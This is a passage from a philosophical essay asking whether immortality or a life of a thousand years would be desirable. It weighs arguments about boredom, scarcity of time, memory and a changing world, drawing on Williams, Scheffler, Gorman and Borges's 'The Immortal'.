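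Fischer replies that people who could not die could still suffer pain, disfigurement, separation from those they love, and financial ruin, so risking these would still take courage. Parents would still have to protect their children from injury, and an unjust distribution of goods could still leave people in misery. Borges's story supports Fischer here, since the Immortals were plainly unjust to leave the man in the quarry.

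Trisel thinks these virtues would survive but count for less. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades gives up his life. An immortal soldier would risk only injury and save the others only from injury. The American bioethicist Leon Kass goes further, writing, "The immortals cannot be noble." Trisel adds that a mortal who volunteers overseas for two years gives up part of a limited supply of time, whereas an immortal has as much time left afterwards as before.

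The stakes might not always be lower, however, because death also ends suffering. If a truly immortal soldier could end up buried alive for ten thousand years, throwing himself on the grenade might take more courage than it does now. Fischer similarly argues that the pain of a failed marriage could go on indefinitely, which may be a further reason to avoid one. Nussbaum later revised her view and no longer held that human values depend on mortality in this way.

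### Is scarcity a condition of value?

Samuel Scheffler gives the most general form of the significance argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, summarises it as the claim that scarcity of time is a condition of value in human life. Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this with the philosopher John Rawls's account of justice. Rawls thought people need justice only where goods are moderately scarce, because people with plenty of everything wouldn't need to divide it up. Similarly, Scheffler thinks we need to value some things above others because we don't have time for all of them.

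This explains why we have to rank things, but it is less obvious that it explains why anything is worth having. People will give up much more for a glass of water in the desert than beside a river, but it relieves the same thirst in both places. Someone with unlimited time could spend an afternoon with a friend without giving up anything for good, and the afternoon could be just as enjoyable. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin make the related point that even if Scheffler is right that immortals could not value things as we do, immortals might still care about things, since Scheffler accepts that valuing something is not the same as caring about it.

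Occasions can also be scarce, even when time is not. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin note that Niko Kolodny, in his comments on Scheffler, makes points like theirs about the pyramids and the child's first steps. An immortal who missed such an occasion could regret it forever. Scheffler could answer that a few unrepeatable occasions are not enough to sustain our whole practice of valuing things. But there are many such occasions, since every conversation with a particular person at a particular time happens only once, and so does every childhood.

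In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler argues that our confidence in our values depends far more on expecting other people to live on after us than on expecting to live on ourselves. He still thinks that we need to die to keep that confidence. Yet if so much of what we care about concerns other people, a person who could not die would still have a great deal to lose, at least as long as those other people could die.

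Rufus overlooks this when he presents his failure to say goodbye to Homer as natural for men to whom nothing happens only once. If they had gone on wandering the earth at random for ever, they probably would have met again. But they were looking for the river that would make them mortal, and either of them could have found it first.

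## Do the arguments apply to a life of several centuries, or to one that can be ended?

Medical immortality would probably not last forever. Big Questions Online cites an estimate from the philosopher Stephen Cave that someone who had it would live for about 6,000 years. If that is an average and the risk of a fatal accident is the same every year, that person would have about an 85% chance of reaching 1,000.

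An essay from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college argues that everyone would eventually die in an accident, because nobody can reduce the risk to zero. That is true if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. If it kept shrinking fast enough, a few lucky people might live forever. A fixed minimum seems more realistic, so in practice medical immortality would be a kind of radical life extension, meaning a healthy life of centuries or more that eventually ends.

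### A thousand years

Suppose Anna will stay healthy until she dies at 1,000, and can end her life earlier if she wants to. Rufus's claim that everything happens to everyone fails for her. An event with a 1% chance of happening to her each century has only about a 10% chance of happening in her lifetime. She would have to live about 46,000 years to have a 99% chance of seeing it, and longer for rarer events. So she can't assume that whatever she leaves undone will get done anyway.

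The significance argument still applies to Anna, but with less force. A five-year doctorate would take up half a percent of her life, compared with about 6% of an eighty-year life. If careers last forty years, she could have more than twenty, so choosing the wrong one would matter much less to her than to us. Christopher Belshaw, a philosopher who takes this worry more seriously than boredom, thinks it has little to do with endlessness, because someone who expected to live for a million years would hardly change her plans on learning that she would live for ever. That seems right, but Anna is much closer to us, since she would still have to give up most of what she might have done.

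*Mortality, Meaning, and the End of Philosophy* (Papademas, 2026) argues that death gives a life its shape as a story and that scarce time gives our commitments their urgency. On this view, meaning is threatened once people see death as a technical obstacle rather than an inescapable limit, even if death is never completely abolished. Papademas allows that some life extension might leave meaning intact. Anna's life may therefore keep its meaning, because she knows that she will die at 1,000, while someone who expected to live to 200 but regarded every death as a preventable accident might lose it. It is hard to believe that this person would lose their sense of urgency and Anna would keep hers, when Anna expects to live 800 years longer.

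Boredom could come well within a thousand years. EM was bored by the age of 342, and infinite time only gives everyone else long enough to become bored too. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), reads Williams as showing that people can die too late, after they have outlived their reasons to live, as well as too early. Behrendt, in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be* (2022), likewise reads the essay as mainly a case against long life. If they are right, Anna could run out of reasons to live with six centuries left.

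### How soon would her interests run out?

In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman distinguishes fleeting boredom from insurmountable boredom. Fleeting boredom is mistaken, because the thing can still interest the person who is bored with it. Someone who has just watched her favourite film five times in a row can't face a sixth, but a few months later she enjoys it again. After a hundred viewings, her boredom may be insurmountable because she has used up everything in the film that could interest her. Gorman thinks that a person could become insurmountably bored with life as a whole, and would then be correct to believe that nothing left could hold her interest.

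Gorman's explanation is that being interested in something means using capacities such as attention, memory and judgement, and that a given pursuit may offer a person only so many ways to use them. A person also can't take up just any new pursuit. *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death* gives the example of someone who wants to share her grandmother's passion for opera and listens to it again and again, but never comes to care about it. The world may contain infinitely many pursuits, but each person has a "personal library" of those she could care about, and it may be finite. Needing a reason to live would not enlarge it much. Gorman doubts that it would work to take up bird-watching only to have something to live for.

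Some people might never run out of things to interest them. A painter could always try to paint her best picture yet, with new subjects and techniques, provided she never knew that she had reached her limit. Whether she would stay interested forever depends on her psychology, so Gorman treats intolerable boredom as only a risk. Gorman adds that nobody is in a good position to know whether they would stay interested.

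Anna's library can be finite. If each project lasted forty years and she took them one at a time, twenty-five would fill a thousand years. Most people have interests they will never have time for, though few could name twenty-five they would live for. She could also discover new ones as she went, as people do now. Nobody knows how many projects a typical person could care about this much. EM, the standard example of someone who ran out, is a character in a play, so her case is little evidence about real people.

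### A world that moves on

Anna might keep all her interests but find that the world gave her fewer and fewer chances to pursue them. Behrendt finds this possibility in a short, usually overlooked passage of Williams's essay. Williams writes that if EM's character stays fixed while her experiences vary greatly, she must become detached, so that the experiences happen to her without really affecting her. Her problem would then be too much change, which we wouldn't normally call boredom.

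Behrendt connects this with older people's familiar complaint that things are getting worse. A woman wants to read a book that turns out to exist only in digital form. The small towns where she hoped to retire have filled with chain stores, and younger people have never heard of the music she loves. She can still listen to it at home, but she had taken for granted that other people would care about it too, and that was part of what it meant to her. Behrendt calls this shared background "communal value scaffolding". As it disappears, the woman withdraws to protect what she values, which leaves her even more alone with it. She still has desires, unlike EM, but she can no longer act on them with much conviction.

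Each of these changes is small, but Behrendt thinks the damage comes from their accumulation, and a great many would accumulate in a thousand years. An Englishwoman who turned 1,000 in 2026 would have been forty in 1066, and nobody else alive would share her mother tongue. Joseph Cartaphilus, who speaks several languages fluently and badly, is much like her. She would be better off if everyone lived to 1,000, because her generation would still be around, and customs might change more slowly with so many old people to keep them up.

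Mitchell-Yellin also thinks that the main danger lies in the world. He reaches this view by replacing Williams's desires with values. Once a man has the watch he wanted, his desire to get it is satisfied. But if he values the watch, he goes on caring about it, minding the scratches and wanting to look after it. Looking after something is rarely finished, so success is less likely to end a value than a desire. The capacity to care also need not wear out with use. His example is a woman in her eighties, married since she was eighteen, who lies beside her dying husband and holds his hand.

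Values are vulnerable because they depend on their objects. If a recycling plant melts down the watch, Mitchell-Yellin argues, its owner can wish it still existed, but it no longer makes sense for him to value it. He says the same of a relationship after one of the two people has died, and he thinks landscapes, works of art and careers can be lost this way too. A widow has certainly lost something that gave her a reason to live, though people may disagree about whether she still values her marriage. If Anna were the only person who lived for a thousand years, she would lose a whole generation of friends about a dozen times. She would be left with nothing to live for only if she stopped coming to value new people and things, and Mitchell-Yellin does not claim that she would.

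### Would forgetting help?

Belshaw suggests that a very long life would be easier to bear if people could not remember very far back or imagine very far ahead. Someone watching *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is bored partly because she remembers the other nineteen. Belshaw imagines people whose memory and imagination each reach about fifty years, fading gradually towards that limit. They would know that they had seen the play hundreds of times, so they would not be deceived, but they would remember only a few of the performances. They would also know that they could start a new career in three centuries, but because they could not really imagine doing so, the choice in front of them would still feel important. Borges's Homer, who weeps at the rain after forgetting most of the *Odyssey*, is a little like these people.

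Gorman doubts that forgetting would be so convenient. People might remember exactly the experiences that had interested them most, just as they remember their graduation much better than an ordinary day a week or two later. Gorman also imagines a patient who can no longer enjoy anything. Her therapist offers her a pill that will erase some of her memories so that she can enjoy the same things again. If that seems a bleak way to live, then repeating projects we have forgotten might feel futile too. Gorman admits that people differ, since some reread *Harry Potter* whenever their memory of it begins to fade and others see no point.

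A contributor to Mortality Matters, a podcast about death and meaning, objects that boredom is not just a side effect that forgetting could relieve, because Williams's point was that whatever makes life good would eventually be used up. This is a good objection to the drug Williams rejected, but forgetting does more than dull the feeling of boredom. If someone is bored with a play because she has no new way to engage with it, forgetting the play gives her back some of the old ways.

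Gorman also worries that someone who lost too much memory might no longer be the same person. Mitchell-Yellin cites evidence that makes this less alarming. Strohminger and Nichols asked people to imagine meeting someone they had known at 25 and had not seen for forty years. Participants were more likely to judge that the acquaintance had become a different person if his moral traits had changed than if his memory had. These are judgements about other people over four decades, and they may concern only what someone is like, so they don't settle whether Anna at 900 would be the same person she was at 40. But they suggest that she could forget a good deal and still seem like herself, as long as she kept her values.

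In *Longevity*, MacLean (2024) describes the very short view of the future his mother had at 85, when she had Alzheimer's disease. She was mostly cheerful and enjoyed company and walks, but she dismissed any plans more than six months ahead as irrelevant. He says she still wanted to live but had no interest in being alive in the medium term. Belshaw's fifty years, by contrast, leave room for raising a family or learning a profession. Even so, shortening someone's view of the future may protect her enjoyment of the present partly by weakening her reasons for wanting centuries more.

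### What research on boredom adds

Elpidorou (2017), in *The good of boredom*, argues that ordinary, passing boredom helps to regulate our behaviour and can contribute to personal growth. As the University of Louisville's *Philosophy of the blasé* (2025) explains his view, boredom feels bad, so it pushes people to look for something better, such as a new job or hobby. If so, Anna's boredom would often be useful to her, because it would prompt her to move on, and in a long life she would have time to do it. But it would help only while she had something to move on to, and whether she always would is the point in dispute.

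According to In-Mind's *Bug or feature?*, much of what researchers know about boredom comes from education, and students get bored when their work is badly matched to their abilities and they attach little value to it. This fits Gorman's view that boredom depends on the relation between a person and an activity, not on repetition alone. But a lesson lasts about an hour, and nobody on record has lived much beyond 120. Classroom research can help to explain what causes boredom, but it can't tell us whether a healthy woman of 600 would still find activities that suited her.

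### The option to stop

Suppose that Anna, at 100, is deciding whether to accept another 900 years. Count each year she enjoys as a gain of 1 and each year of insurmountable boredom as a loss of 1. If she never tires of life, she gains 900. If she tires of it at 400 and can't stop, she has 300 good years followed by 600 bad ones, a net loss of 300. If she can stop, but takes 50 bored years to be sure that she wants to, she still gains 250. She should therefore accept if she has the option to stop, since she gains whether or not she tires of life. Without that option, she should accept only if the chance of tiring at 400 is below 75%.

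The expected-value calculation fails for true immortality. Gorman points out that even a 3% chance of an infinitely bad outcome has a value of minus infinity, while a 97% chance of an infinitely good one has a value of plus infinity, and standard decision theory has no way to combine them. Gorman also suggests that living for ever may be what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative choice, because nobody can know what it would be like without having lived for a very long time. Anna can't know in advance what being 600 is like either, but she can find out by living that long, and she can then change her mind.

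So if Anna can end her life, the risk of boredom is a poor reason for her to refuse the extra centuries. That does not refute Williams, since a woman who ends her life at 450 because nothing interests her any more has done what he predicted. Anna may also find it hard to judge when to stop. As Belshaw observes, someone with five bleak years left can reasonably conclude that things will not improve, but someone with an endless future would find this much harder to conclude. With 550 years left, Anna would face some of the same difficulty. She might endure decades of misery in case things improved, or end her life during a boredom that would have passed.

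The option of ending her life helps even less with the other objections. If having plenty of time makes choices less important, it does so from the start, long before she considers dying. The option also would not help with everything Behrendt describes. EM has always expected to be part of the future, so for her the decline of what she values becomes a question of whether to go on living. Long-lived mortals also care about what other people will value after they are gone. If Anna were distressed that nobody would sing the old songs, dying would end her distress without ensuring that anyone sang them.

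MacLean thinks that Williams was wrong about boredom and that healthy old people can reasonably want to go on living, but he denies that more good years necessarily make a full life better. Rembrandt painted nearly a hundred self-portraits, and the discovery of one more would not make him a greater artist. But MacLean was thinking of perhaps twenty to fifty extra years. In 900 years a painter could also become a physicist and bring up several families, which would add much more to a life than one more self-portrait adds to Rembrandt's work. What counts as a full life can also change. MacLean notes that American life expectancy has risen by more than thirty years since 1900 and that this has changed people's sense of what is normal. If everyone lived to 1,000, people would probably think of a death at 90 as we think of a death in childhood.

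In *We Should Want Immortality* (2024), an interview, John Martin Fischer says he favours radical life extension over true immortality because it leaves the option of dying. A contributor to Mortality Matters accuses him of defending true immortality and then retreating to medical immortality when the objections become too strong. The complaint would be fair if he used the case for medical immortality to support true immortality. But the case for medical immortality is worth making for its own sake, and it is the one that could matter in practice.

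In their recent book-length debate, *Should You Choose to Live Forever?*, Cave argues against Fischer that endless life would lead to boredom and meaninglessness, or to overpopulation and injustice. But a blog summary of the book quotes Cave as granting that more life might be better. His worry about overpopulation applies to Anna's world too. If the earth can support only so many people at once, a life of 1,000 years takes the place of about twelve lives of eighty years. MacLean sees no reason to think that a society with fewer and longer lives would be better than one with more and shorter ones.
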